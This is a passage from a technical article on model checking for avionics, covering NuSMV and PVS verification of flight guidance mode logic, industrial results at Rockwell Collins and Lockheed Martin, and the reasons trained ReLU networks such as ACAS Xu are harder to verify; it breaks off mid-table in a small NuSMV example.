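| 4 | Navigation, Altitude Select, Flight Level Change, air data | 181 | several hours, later about four minutes |
| 5 | Approach, Go Around, independent operation of the sides | 281 | about an hour |

The jump at version 4 shows how suddenly a symbolic model checker can reach its limit. The Minnesota team brought the time back down by changing the translator, mainly so that it no longer stored values that NuSMV could compute from other variables. Even so, an hour was too long to wait after every small correction, so while debugging, the engineers checked lateral and vertical modes separately and repeated everything on the full model afterwards. (Tribble and colleagues also give the final number of properties as 293, the total of their list of safety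 properties, without explaining the difference.)

### The errors in the mode logic

One requirement was that pressing the heading switch must select Heading Select if it is not already selected. NuSMV found that the system ignored the switch if another event in the same step took precedence or if the side was inactive. The engineers kept the logic and changed the requirement so that it applies only to the active side, and only if no higher-priority event occurs at the same time. Miller and colleagues concede that the condition about the active side probably had little value, since engineers already knew it. But this kind of correction was common, and Tribble and colleagues revised virtually all of the original English requirements.

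In some of the more serious counterexamples, two mutually exclusive modes were active together, and in others no mode was active although one had to be. Simulation had not revealed these errors. Many of them came from simultaneous inputs, such as a pilot pressing a switch in the same step in which the system captures a navigation signal. The toy autopilot had a similar fault, which occurred only when the pilot pressed both switches.

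Of the 41 input variables, 20 only carry the state of the other side and have no effect while this side is active. Any number of the remaining 21 can change in the same step, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, combinations of changes. No engineer can think through them all for every state. Some specification methods assume that only one input changes at a time, so logic outside the model must guarantee this.

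The engineers instead put the guarantee into the model. They gave every input event a priority, and in each step the mode logic responds only to the most urgent event. Two refinements made this workable:

- Some events can share a step because their order does not matter. A change of lateral mode, for instance, often has no bearing on a change of vertical mode. The priorities therefore form three branches, the longest with eleven levels, instead of a single list.
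- The system must not miss some events, such as the capture of a navigation signal. For these, the logic tests whether the condition is true, not whether it has just become true. The condition is still true one step later, so the system can respond as soon as nothing more urgent occurs.

NuSMV then confirmed that the safety and functional requirements held with these priorities. Tribble and colleagues write that without this check they would have allowed only one event per step, because they could not have convinced themselves that anything else was safe. The drawback of the repair is that the system discards a switch press that coincides with a more urgent event. They acknowledge that aviation experts would have to judge whether the order of priorities is sensible.

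Reading the counterexamples took more effort than obtaining them. NuSMV prints the initial value of every variable and then only the values that change at each step, and the translated model had several hundred variables with long, automatically generated names. The engineers rearranged the output into a table with one column per step, which made it much easier to see what had gone wrong.

### Searching for mode confusion

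A flight guidance system can meet all its requirements and still cause mode confusion, in which pilots believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one or do not understand how it behaves in the current mode. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73 per cent said they had selected a wrong mode by mistake. They looked in the flight guidance model for features that earlier research had linked to mode confusion.

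Joshi and colleagues deliberately stated properties they expected to be false and learned from the counterexamples, whereas engineers normally state a property that should be true and hope to prove it. For example, they began with nineteen known ways of entering Roll Hold, a default mode that pilots never select directly and that becomes active when another lateral mode turns off.

1. They checked that each of the nineteen conditions really led to Roll Hold. This exposed some exceptions. One condition was that a pilot presses the Flight Level Change switch while the mode labels are off, but if somebody presses the heading switch in the same step, the system selects Heading Select instead.
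2. They corrected the conditions and then claimed that there was no other way into Roll Hold.
3. The attempt to prove this claim failed and revealed two more ways. With these added to the list, the proof succeeded.

None of the twenty-one ways seemed surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to list them all.

The same method can show everything a switch does. The flight director switch turns a pilot's guidance cues on and off, and it also affects the mode labels. If the labels are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are on, pressing it turns them off unless this pilot's cues were off before the press, the aircraft is flying too fast, the autopilot is engaged, or the other pilot's cues are on. Pilots can see all of this on their own display except the other pilot's cues, so they cannot always predict what the switch will do. Joshi and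 colleagues call this a hidden mode, meaning that the system behaves differently without any indication to the pilot. They doubt that this one matters much. Pilots and human-factors specialists have to judge that, because no tool can decide whether a correct description of a switch is also confusing.

Much of this work used PVS, a theorem prover from the research institute SRI International. A theorem prover uses rules of logic to derive a statement from the model's definitions, usually with a person choosing the main steps. Because it does not explore states, the effort required does not depend directly on how many there are.

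| | NuSMV | PVS |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the user | state the property, interpret the counterexample | guide the proof, sometimes for hours or days |
| Time to run | grew steadily with the model | usually under twenty seconds once the proof exists |
| If the property is false | one counterexample at a time | all unproved cases remain visible |

PVS was also necessary because CTL cannot express every useful property. For example, two different combinations of modes should never look the same to the pilot. This requirement compares two arbitrary states, and neither has to lead to the other. A CTL formula starts from one state and follows its possible futures, so it cannot refer to a second, unrelated state. PVS can express the requirement directly, as a statement that any two states with different modes also have different displays. Joshi and colleagues proved this for the active side of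 the model.

Miller and colleagues also tried to prove in PVS that the system never ignores the flight director switch unless a more urgent event occurs. They could not complete the proof for the case in which the aircraft is flying too fast, because the specification gives the switch no effect then if the guidance cues are already on. After the engineers added this exception, PVS ran the proof in just under ten seconds. There may be a good reason for keeping the cues on when the aircraft is too fast, but a pilot who does not know about the exception could think the switch is broken.

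### From Simulink diagrams to NuSMV

Few avionics companies write their designs in RSML-e. Many use Simulink, in which engineers draw a system as blocks connected by signals, often with Stateflow, which adds diagrams of states and transitions. SCADE is a similar tool. Flight code can be generated from these diagrams, so engineers would have to update a separate verification model whenever the diagrams changed. Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, describe a set of translators that removes this duplicate work.

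The translators first convert a diagram into Lustre, a textual language in which one equation defines each signal at every time step. They reject diagrams that they cannot translate unambiguously. Lustre suits NuSMV because both treat a step as a single action: the system reads its inputs, then computes its outputs and next state together. A warning that stays on after a fault has occurred once might look like this in Lustre:

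```
warning = fault or (false -> pre warning);
```

The expression `pre warning` means the value of the signal one step earlier, and `false ->` supplies a value for the first step, which has no predecessor. NuSMV needs a state variable to remember the earlier value:

```
VAR
  was_on : boolean;
DEFINE
  warning := fault | was_on;
ASSIGN
  init(was_on) := FALSE;
  next(was_on) := warning;
```

If ten blocks in a diagram refer to the previous value of the same signal, a naive translation could create ten state variables that always hold the same value. The translator removes as much of this redundant state as it can. It rewrites the Lustre program in a series of passes, from about a dozen to more than sixty depending on the target, until the program is close enough to NuSMV's language to be written out directly in it. The program is still valid Lustre after every pass, so the developers could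 use ordinary Lustre tools to look for mistakes in the translator. In the most extreme case the article reports, such optimisations cut NuSMV's running time on a model from over 29 hours to less than a second, which shows that the way a model is written can matter more than the speed of the computer.

The translators must also preserve details that are easy to overlook in a drawing. The article illustrates this with a microwave oven controller, which must never cook with the door open. NuSMV found a run in which it did. When the door opened, one transition would suspend cooking and another would count down the remaining time. The diagram gave the countdown higher priority, so the oven would have kept cooking until the time ran out. Swapping the priorities fixed the error. Even this small model has 9.8 million reachable states, because it contains two whole numbers between 0 and 639, which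 alone have 640 × 640, or 409,600, combinations.

Other translators convert Lustre to PVS, to the input languages of other model checkers, and to C and Ada. When NuSMV finds a counterexample, the tools turn it into a spreadsheet or a script that replays it in a simulator, so engineers no longer have to read NuSMV's raw output.

### Mode logic and displays in commercial products

The flight guidance model was a research exercise, and the specification by Miller and colleagues leaves out parts of a full system, such as recovery from failed sensors. The errors found in the model show that the method works on logic of this kind, but not how many errors it would find in a manufacturer's own designs.

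Better evidence on that point comes from the FCS 5000, a family of flight control systems that Rockwell Collins makes for business and regional jets. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that its mode logic had 36 modes, 172 events and 488 transitions, and that NuSMV checked properties of it in seconds. Formal verification of an early version exposed 26 errors, of which the model checker found 17. The product's engineers judged that traditional methods, such as testing and inspection, could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed another.

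A larger application was the ADGS-2100, a Rockwell Collins system that runs the cockpit displays of commercial aircraft. Its window manager controls which information appears on which screen. When a component fails, it must also select the information the pilots need most and send it from a working source to the most suitable screen. An error could leave the crew without critical flight data.

The window manager consists of 16,117 basic Simulink blocks in 4,295 subsystems. All its variables are Booleans or enumerations, so the engineers did not have to abstract any numbers. They divided it into five components and checked each separately. The smallest has 9.8 × 10⁹ reachable states and the largest 1.5 × 10³⁷. A computer that listed a billion states per second would need more than 10²⁰ years to list those of the largest component. Using BDDs, NuSMV has handled even larger models, with more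 than 10¹²⁰ reachable states, according to the 2010 article by Miller and colleagues.

The checks found 98 errors in early versions of the window manager. The 2010 article does not grade them by severity, so it is unclear how many would have endangered a flight if they had not been fixed. The article also reports that every translation at first required a good deal of manual work. By the end of the project, translation was automatic and took minutes, and the window manager's developers were checking the properties themselves after every design change.

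Accounts of the project differ on the number of properties. The 2010 article and Miller's retrospective both give 563, whereas Cofer, Whalen and Miller give 593 in an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*. The figure of 563 is the better choice because it appears in the two more detailed accounts, but these share an author and much of their wording, so neither independently confirms the other. All three give 98 errors.

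### Model checking against testing

None of these projects shows what ordinary testing would have found in the same software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for a direct comparison of testing and model checking in a programme called Certification Technologies for Advanced Flight Critical Systems (CerTA FCS). In its first phase, one team tested the flight control software of a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft and another checked it with NuSMV, both working from the same requirements. The teams communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer, so that neither could influence the other.

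The comparison covered redundancy management, the part of the software that compares readings from three equivalent sensors, rejects faulty sensors and decides when to trust them again. Storm (2009) breaks down the model-checking results in a Lockheed Martin presentation, *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*.

| Component | Reachable states | Properties | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
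| Voting among three sensors | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 48 | 5 |
| Failure processing | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 6 | 3 |
| Reset manager | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | 62 | 12 |

The testing team spent more time but found no errors. Storm puts testing at 60 per cent of the total effort and model checking at 40. This agrees with Cofer and colleagues, who report that model checking took one-third less time, and with Miller, who writes that testing took almost half as much time again. The 2010 article states that testing took "almost half as much time" as model checking, which is probably a slip for Miller's figure. The hours for model checking include diagnosing and correcting errors in the software, whereas those for testing cover only writing, running and repairing test cases.

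A score of twelve to nil still overstates the difference. Both Storm and the 2010 article explain that the tests were not a comprehensive test programme, and that this was the main reason they found nothing. The twelve errors were also of unequal weight:

| Classification | Errors | Would a full test programme probably have found them? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 4 | one of the four |
| Severity 4 | 2 | both |
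| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 | no estimate |
| Duplicate of another error | 1 | no estimate |
| Requirement not yet implemented in this version | 3 | no estimate |

None of the errors were of severity 1 or 2, the only levels that affect the safety of flight. Storm estimates that model checking's clearest advantage over thorough testing was finding three errors of severity 3. Such errors tended to involve intermittent failures, two failures at almost the same moment, or particular sequences of failures. To find them, a tester would have to think of the right combination and reproduce its timing.

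Rockwell Collins supplied the model-checking team and had helped to develop the translators, so the team was unusually skilled, and another company's engineers might have needed longer. But Lockheed Martin, whose team did the testing and found no errors, reached the same conclusion about the value of model checking. Miller still considers testing necessary to show that the finished product works on its own hardware, which is not part of a NuSMV model. NuSMV also can't check everything in a flight control system. The second phase of CerTA FCS dealt with code full of floating-point numbers, for which the team had to use another tool.

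### How many properties are enough?

NuSMV can prove that a model satisfies 62 properties or 563, but engineers can't tell from those proofs whether the model would fail a property they didn't check. Testers can measure coverage, such as the share of a program's branches that their tests have executed, but in 2010 Miller and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for a list of properties. In their experience, checking more properties finds more errors, which gives no indication of when to stop. Storm also lists the completeness of the requirements as an open gap.

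Tribble and colleagues derived safety properties for a flight guidance system by working backwards from hazards. They first listed the hazards the system can cause, such as incorrect guidance or a wrong indication of the current mode. For each major hazard, they traced the failures that could lead to it back to particular parts of the software, then wrote down what each part must do to prevent it. As a cross-check, they also worked forwards from failures in each part to the hazards. The two analyses did not match at first, and reconciling them took several rounds. Of the resulting 293 safety properties, 166 concerned mode selection. The method ties each property to a real danger, but it produces no properties for hazards that nobody thinks of.

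A long list of properties can also include some that NuSMV proves only because they never apply. Tribble and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the guidance cues must be on whenever a pilot has manually selected a lateral mode. If a mistake in the model's definition of "manually selected" makes it false in every state, the requirement never applies, and NuSMV reports a proof. An engineer can guard against this by also asking NuSMV to prove that the condition never occurs. If that proof succeeds, something is wrong. Translating English requirements into CTL can also introduce errors, so two people on the team translated each property independently and compared the results.

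Engineers can also test a list of properties by deliberately breaking the model. If every property still holds, the list does not cover the part they broke. Rockwell Collins did something similar in an earlier project on the AAMP5, a microprocessor for avionics. According to Miller, the company hid two subtle errors in the processor's internal code before SRI International began verifying it with PVS, and the proofs exposed both. Two errors are a small sample, however, and people tend to plant the kinds of error they already know about.

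The mode confusion analysis suggests a more systematic approach. Joshi and colleagues set out to describe, for every switch, how each part of the system's state responds to it. A complete set of these descriptions covers every response to a pilot's action, and each one is short enough for a pilot to review. This is feasible because mode logic has a limited number of named switches and modes. But the set amounts to a second specification of the system, and if the engineers derive it from the model's behaviour, it will reproduce the model's mistakes until a reviewer recognises them.

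## Why is a learned controller so much harder to check?

NuSMV cannot handle even some hand-written control laws. In the second phase of CerTA FCS, the US Air Force programme that had compared NuSMV with testing, the model-checking team moved from logic to arithmetic and studied the Effector Blender, which computes commands for the six control surfaces of an unmanned aircraft similar to the one in the first phase.

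### The Effector Blender

The Effector Blender takes 32 floating-point numbers and a 3 × 6 matrix of floating-point numbers as input, manipulates the matrix repeatedly, and outputs six commands. Miller and colleagues count over 2,000 basic Simulink blocks in its 166 subsystems. The cockpit window manager had about eight times as many blocks, but NuSMV could check it because its signals were all Booleans and enumerations. In the usual 32-bit format, the blender's 50 input numbers alone would take 1,600 Boolean variables, and the software also multiplies variables together.

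The team therefore switched to Prover, a commercial model checker based on an SMT solver. Prover could reason about linear arithmetic on real numbers and about the individual bits of integers, but not about floating-point numbers. So the team extended its translators to convert each floating-point number to a fixed-point number, which has a set number of binary places, and then to an integer. The blender's designers supplied the scaling factor. Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would not have worked, because much of the blender's arithmetic is nonlinear. It would also have hidden faults such as overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for its format.

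This conversion loses precision. If it keeps eight binary places, for example, 1.001 and 1 both become the integer 256, so a command that exceeds a limit of 1 by 0.001 appears to respect it. The method was therefore unsound, because Prover could report a proof for the converted model even though the original software violated the property. Counterexamples were still useful because the team could replay them in a simulation of the original model to see whether the errors were real.

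Choosing the properties was also difficult. The requirements described the blender and the aircraft together, and a model of both was too large for Prover. After consulting the designers, the team checked whether each command always stayed between upper and lower limits that the software computes as it runs. Even for this, the team had to split the blender into several levels of components, check the smallest ones with Prover, and combine the results in proofs by hand.

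The work exposed five design errors and several potential errors that defensive programming had masked, but it did not guarantee that the blender was correct. Miller doubts that product developers would have time to learn such approximate techniques.

A trained ReLU network is hard to check because of the number of simple operations it contains and the way they depend on one another. The operations themselves are simpler than the blender's. The network's weights are constants, so it never multiplies one varying quantity by another, and it contains no trigonometric functions. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic can therefore represent it exactly, apart from rounding.

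### Why the number of states is a poor guide

Rounding each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network to 16 bits leaves 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible input combinations. That is far too many to test one by one, but NuSMV has handled models with more than 10¹²⁰ reachable states. NuSMV's limit is the size of the BDDs, which depends on the structure of the sets they represent.

Bryant, in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams*, compares how fast the diagrams grow with the number of variables for some common functions:

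| Function | Best variable order | Worst variable order |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (depends only on how many inputs are 1) | linear to quadratic | the same, since the order has no effect |
| Any bit of a sum of two integers | linear | exponential |
| Middle bits of a product of two integers | exponential | exponential |

Addition stays small because little information has to pass from one part of the calculation to the next. Imagine a circuit as a row of blocks, with all signals running from left to right. If at most w wires cross any gap between blocks, the parts on the left can send at most 2ʷ different messages to the parts on the right. A BDD that tests the inputs in the same order needs at most one node per message at each level. For n inputs, this gives the bound

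$$\text{number of nodes} \le n \cdot 2^{w}$$

Bryant's adder circuit has w = 3 because, besides the input bits, it passes on only a carry, as in addition on paper. Its BDD therefore has at most eight nodes per input bit, however long the numbers are.

In an ACAS Xu network, each hidden layer passes 50 numbers to the next. At 16 bits each, that takes 800 wires. The upper bound on the BDD's size is then 80 · 2⁸⁰⁰ nodes, which is useless because there are only 2⁸⁰ possible inputs. The BDD could still be small, but the argument that guarantees small diagrams for adders does not guarantee one for a network of this shape.

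### Products and weighted sums

The bounds on multiplication apply when both numbers vary, as in the Effector Blender. Bryant proved in 1991 that a binary decision diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in any variable order. Bollig points out in *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams* that this bound would still allow a diagram of only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers. Philipp Woelfel later raised the bound to about 2^(n/2)/61, or more than 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers.

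Even Woelfel's bound guarantees almost nothing for 16-bit numbers, so practical experience is more informative. Researchers built a BDD for a 16-bit multiplier in 1998, but Bollig knew of no successful construction for 32 bits.

These results do not apply directly to a network, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Multiplying by a constant is much easier. If the BDD tests the input's bits from lowest to highest, the middle bit of the product needs at most 3 · 2^(n/2) nodes for any constant, or 768 nodes for a 16-bit input. A different order can require many more nodes, and for every order, some constant makes the diagram grow exponentially with n.

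A ReLU unit also adds its products together and tests whether the sum is positive. This test is a weighted threshold function, which is true when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value. Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions*, proved that some of these functions have large BDDs in every variable order. They arranged k² Boolean variables in a square grid and gave the variable in row i and column j the weight

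$$w_{i,j} = 2^{i-1} + 2^{j+k-1}$$

The threshold is half the sum of all the weights. Each weight contains one bit for its row and one for its column, so a variable order that keeps the rows together splits up the columns, and vice versa. With k rows and k columns, the diagram needs at least 2^(k/2) nodes at its widest level. For 10,000 variables this is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. For 64 variables it is only 16, whereas the general upper limit that Hosaka and colleagues proved is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The theorem therefore gives little information about a single unit of a small network.

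Large weights do not necessarily produce large diagrams either. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, give the following pair of conditions on three Boolean variables:

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 \le 5$$
$$30001x_1 + 19999x_2 + 39998x_3 \le 50007$$

Both are true unless x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is also 1, so they have the same BDD. When a condition's BDD grows too large, Abío and colleagues split the weights into powers of two and give the resulting formula to a SAT solver. This keeps the formula small, but the solver still has to search for a solution.

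One unit of the first hidden layer is manageable. Suppose it has five 16-bit inputs and integer weights between −128 and 128. The BDD can test the lowest bits of all five inputs, then the next lowest, and so on. Between tests, it has to store only a carry, whose range depends on the size of the weights. It needs at most 1,281 nodes for each of the 80 input bits, or about 100,000 in total.

The difficulty begins when 50 units share the same 80 bits and the next layer combines their results. Halfway through the bits, the BDD must distinguish any two half-read inputs that could still lead to different outputs. There are 2⁴⁰ half-read inputs, about a trillion, and because the BDD must track 50 different carries, few of these inputs may be interchangeable. The theorems don't prove that this happens in a particular trained network, but they do explain why adding memory or choosing a better variable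 order may not be enough.

### Activation patterns

Another way to analyse a ReLU network is to divide its inputs into cases by activation pattern, meaning which ReLUs are active. A ReLU is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed pattern, each active ReLU outputs its weighted sum and each inactive one outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant.

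The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region with flat sides. Linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear inequalities, can quickly determine whether any input in that region violates a property. A verifier could check the regions one by one if there were few enough.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, activation patterns. Many of these cannot occur. For example, the small network from the introduction that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two ReLUs and therefore at most four patterns. But x and −x are never both positive, so both ReLUs can never be active at once.

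Geometry gives a tighter limit for ACAS Xu. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries create at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, patterns for that layer on paper. Within each region, the second layer again has 50 flat boundaries, which can divide it into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Repeating this for all six layers gives a limit of 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, regions. A computer that checked a billion regions per second would need more than 10²¹ years to go through that many.

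The true number may be much smaller, and a property about nearby intruders concerns only part of the input space. Both limits are also far below NuSMV's 10¹²⁰ states. The difference again comes from structure. In mode logic, the same small rules apply across enormous numbers of states, so a BDD can share one subgraph among them. Training places the boundaries wherever they help the network fit its data, and nothing makes them regular enough for this kind of sharing.

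### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the effort of solving them grows with their size, and it calls a method fast if it runs in polynomial time. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

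According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because linear programming can find a counterexample quickly when given the right activation pattern.

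To show that the question is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. A simple version of the translation gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and uses these building blocks:

| Purpose | Expression | Result |
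|---|---|---|
| Force x to be 0 or 1 | x − ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1 |
| Not x | 1 − x | exchanges 0 and 1 |
| a or b or c | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | 0 if all three are 0, otherwise 1 |

The verifier must then check whether some input makes every expression of the first kind 0 and every clause 1. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs only one hidden layer, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

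This analysis assumes exact real numbers. Networks on small computers often use quantised arithmetic, in which each value typically has four to eight bits. After each weighted sum, the computer rounds the result down and limits it to a fixed range. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network satisfied a property at one precision and violated it at another, so a proof about real numbers does not cover the quantised network.

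Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also includes harder problems. The proof starts from formulas that use "for every" and "there is" with Boolean variables, such as "for every x there is a y different from x".

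The trick is to store a whole truth table in one number, with a bit for each case:

1. The network always outputs 01 for x, which represents the cases x = 0 and x = 1.
2. The number for y is a free input, so it can have a different bit in each case. Here, 10 is the right choice.
3. The output condition compares the two numbers bit by bit. They differ in both positions, so the formula is true.

If the formula were "there is a y that differs from every x", y would have to be the same in both cases. The only choices would be 00 and 11, and each matches 01 in one bit, so the formula would be false. With k "for every" variables, the table has up to 2ᵏ cases and each number needs 2ᵏ bits. The proof still works because the description of the network only has to state the width, and writing the number 2ᵏ takes about k binary digits.

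Henzinger and colleagues suggest that this result partly explains why verifiers handle much smaller quantised networks than real-valued ones. It is a weak explanation for eight-bit networks, because the proof depends on numbers that become exponentially wide. If the width is fixed at eight bits, a computer can check a proposed counterexample just by running the network, so the problem is again in NP. The output conditions in the proof are also more general than engineers usually need, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their other explanation is more convincing. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with many steps, which linear programming handles very inefficiently.

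Worst-case complexity also doesn't explain why mode logic is easier to check than networks. Deciding whether a NuSMV model can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete in the length of the model's description. NuSMV could still check the window manager because real mode logic is far from the worst case. A trained network might also be easier to check than the artificial ones in the proofs.

How often a verifier succeeds can depend heavily on the question and on how the verifier represents it. Henzinger and colleagues trained a six-bit network with 52,650 parameters, about four times as many as an ACAS Xu network, to recognise handwritten digits. They then used an SMT solver to check whether small changes to an image's pixels could change the network's answer. For the smallest changes, an existing method settled 92 of 99 cases and their improved version settled all of them. When the changes could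 be four times as large, the existing method settled 1 per cent of cases and the improved one 56 per cent.

Much of the improvement came from calculating each unit's possible range in advance and removing the branches it could never take. Without this step, the share of cases solved across all sizes of change fell from 81 to 23 per cent, although the network and its worst-case complexity were the same. Each case covered only small changes to a single image, however. An aircraft property may cover every intruder within several miles, so there may be fewer branches to remove.

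### Conditions, modules and requirements

The engineers in the flight guidance study made their model small enough to check by replacing each comparison of altitudes with a true-or-false input. Miller reports that every system Rockwell Collins examined had portions that NuSMV could handle, sometimes after small changes of this kind. These portions were often the ones that gave the developers the most trouble.

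A network contains comparisons as well, since each ReLU tests whether its weighted sum is positive. But replacing these tests with free inputs does not remove the arithmetic. Mode logic needs only the answer to a comparison, whereas an active ReLU also passes on a number. Free inputs also discard the connections between the tests, as the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows for x = 3:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output | Possible for x = 3? |
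|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 3 | yes |
| inactive | active | 3 | no |
| active | active | 6 | no |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | no |

The real network always returns its input, but if the model checker can choose the results of the two comparisons freely, it finds false counterexamples with outputs of 6 and 0. In the flight guidance model, impossible combinations of altitudes rarely mattered because most requirements did not depend on how the comparisons were related. In a network, the output depends on these relations at every layer.

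An engineer could add facts that rule out the impossible combinations, but would have to know which facts matter. A pilot or designer can understand and check a condition such as "the altitude is above 10,000 feet," but "the seventeenth unit in the third layer is active" usually doesn't correspond to any condition that anyone has named.

Dividing the system into modules, as the engineers did with the window manager and the Effector Blender, is also less useful here. ACAS Xu is divided into 45 networks, which a verifier can check one at a time, but within each network every unit in a layer normally receives a value from every unit in the layer before. The engineer can calculate ranges for a layer's outputs but has no specification of what that layer is supposed to compute. Cone-of-influence reduction, which NuSMV uses to drop variables that cannot affect a property, removes little because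 nearly everything affects the output.

Finally, the flight guidance system had 281 written requirements, many tied to particular rules or switches. Writing such requirements takes effort even for conventional software. When Brat (2015) applied an SMT-based model checker to Simulink flight models, a significant part of the work was making the requirements precise with the help of domain experts. When a network is trained to copy a table, the table gives the desired advisory at every grid point, but not the reason for it or what should happen between grid points. Engineers can still write requirements for the whole network, such as turning away from a close intruder, but not for each of its 13,305 weights and constants.

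This also makes errors harder to repair. Swapping two priorities repaired the microwave oven controller, but a counterexample from a network identifies a bad input without showing which rule to fix. The engineer can retrain the network with more examples of that kind, but retraining may change any of the weights and introduce errors elsewhere, so the verifier has to check every property again.

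## How can a neural network be written as a model for NuSMV or nuXmv?

An engineer can declare the network's inputs as variables with free values, like the switches of the toy autopilot, and define the output as a function of them. These values don't have to change over time. Each combination of input values is an initial state, and an open-loop property is an invariant that must be true in every initial state.

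### Properties of a whole network

Properties of a whole network usually take the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition".

For local robustness, the region surrounds one chosen input x. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x if it assigns the same label to every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

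For ACAS Xu, the label is the advisory with the lowest score. The definition of robustness does not depend on the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong advisory everywhere is robust. A global version compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs and requires their scores to be close. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

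They also wrote ten properties specific to ACAS Xu. Later studies mostly use the first four, known as P1 to P4. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. s_C is the score for "clear of conflict".

| Property | Situation | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | intruder far away and much slower | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | s_C ≤ 1500 |
| P2 | as for P1 | as for P1 | s_C is not the highest score |
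| P3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 | s_C is not the lowest score |
| P4 | intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but more slowly | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | s_C is not the lowest score |

With subscripts for weak and strong left and right, the requirement in P3 and P4 is

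$$s_{WL} < s_C \;\vee\; s_{WR} < s_C \;\vee\; s_{SL} < s_C \;\vee\; s_{SR} < s_C$$

P1 applies to all 45 networks. P2 applies to the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn. P3 and P4 apply to all but three networks, which cover a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds until loss of vertical separation. Those three are presumably excluded because no turn is needed yet.

These requirements are modest. A network can satisfy P1 and P2 and still advise a needless turn, because neither requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. P3 and P4 require a turn but don't specify its direction. In P3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. P3 therefore tests only whether the network behaves sensibly in an extreme case.

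### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network receives the altitude error e, which is positive when the aircraft is too low, and the climb rate r. Both are whole numbers from −4 to 4. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2e - r), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, e + r - 6), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

and advises a climb if y is positive. In NuSMV's language, a `case` expression can represent each ReLU:

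```
MODULE main
VAR
  e : -4..4;
  r : -4..4;
DEFINE
  s1 := 2*e - r;
  s2 := e + r - 6;
  h1 := case s1 > 0 : s1; TRUE : 0; esac;
  h2 := case s2 > 0 : s2; TRUE : 0; esac;
  y  := h1 - h2;
  climb := y > 0;
INVARSPEC (e >= 2 & r <= 1) -> climb
INVARSPEC e >= 1 -> climb
```

`INVARSPEC` introduces an invariant. The model has 9 × 9 = 81 states, one for each pair of inputs. The hidden units add no states because `DEFINE` only names expressions.

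The first property holds. If e is at least 2 and r is at most 1, then 2e − r is at least 3, so the first ReLU is active. The second ReLU is inactive because e + r − 6 is at most 4 + 1 − 6 = −1. Only one of the four activation patterns remains, and it gives y = 2e − r ≥ 3.

For the second property, all four patterns need checking:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y | Can y be zero or negative when e ≥ 1? |
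|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 2e − r | no, because an active ReLU's sum is positive |
| active | active | e − 2r + 6 | no, the smallest value is 1, at e = 3, r = 4 |
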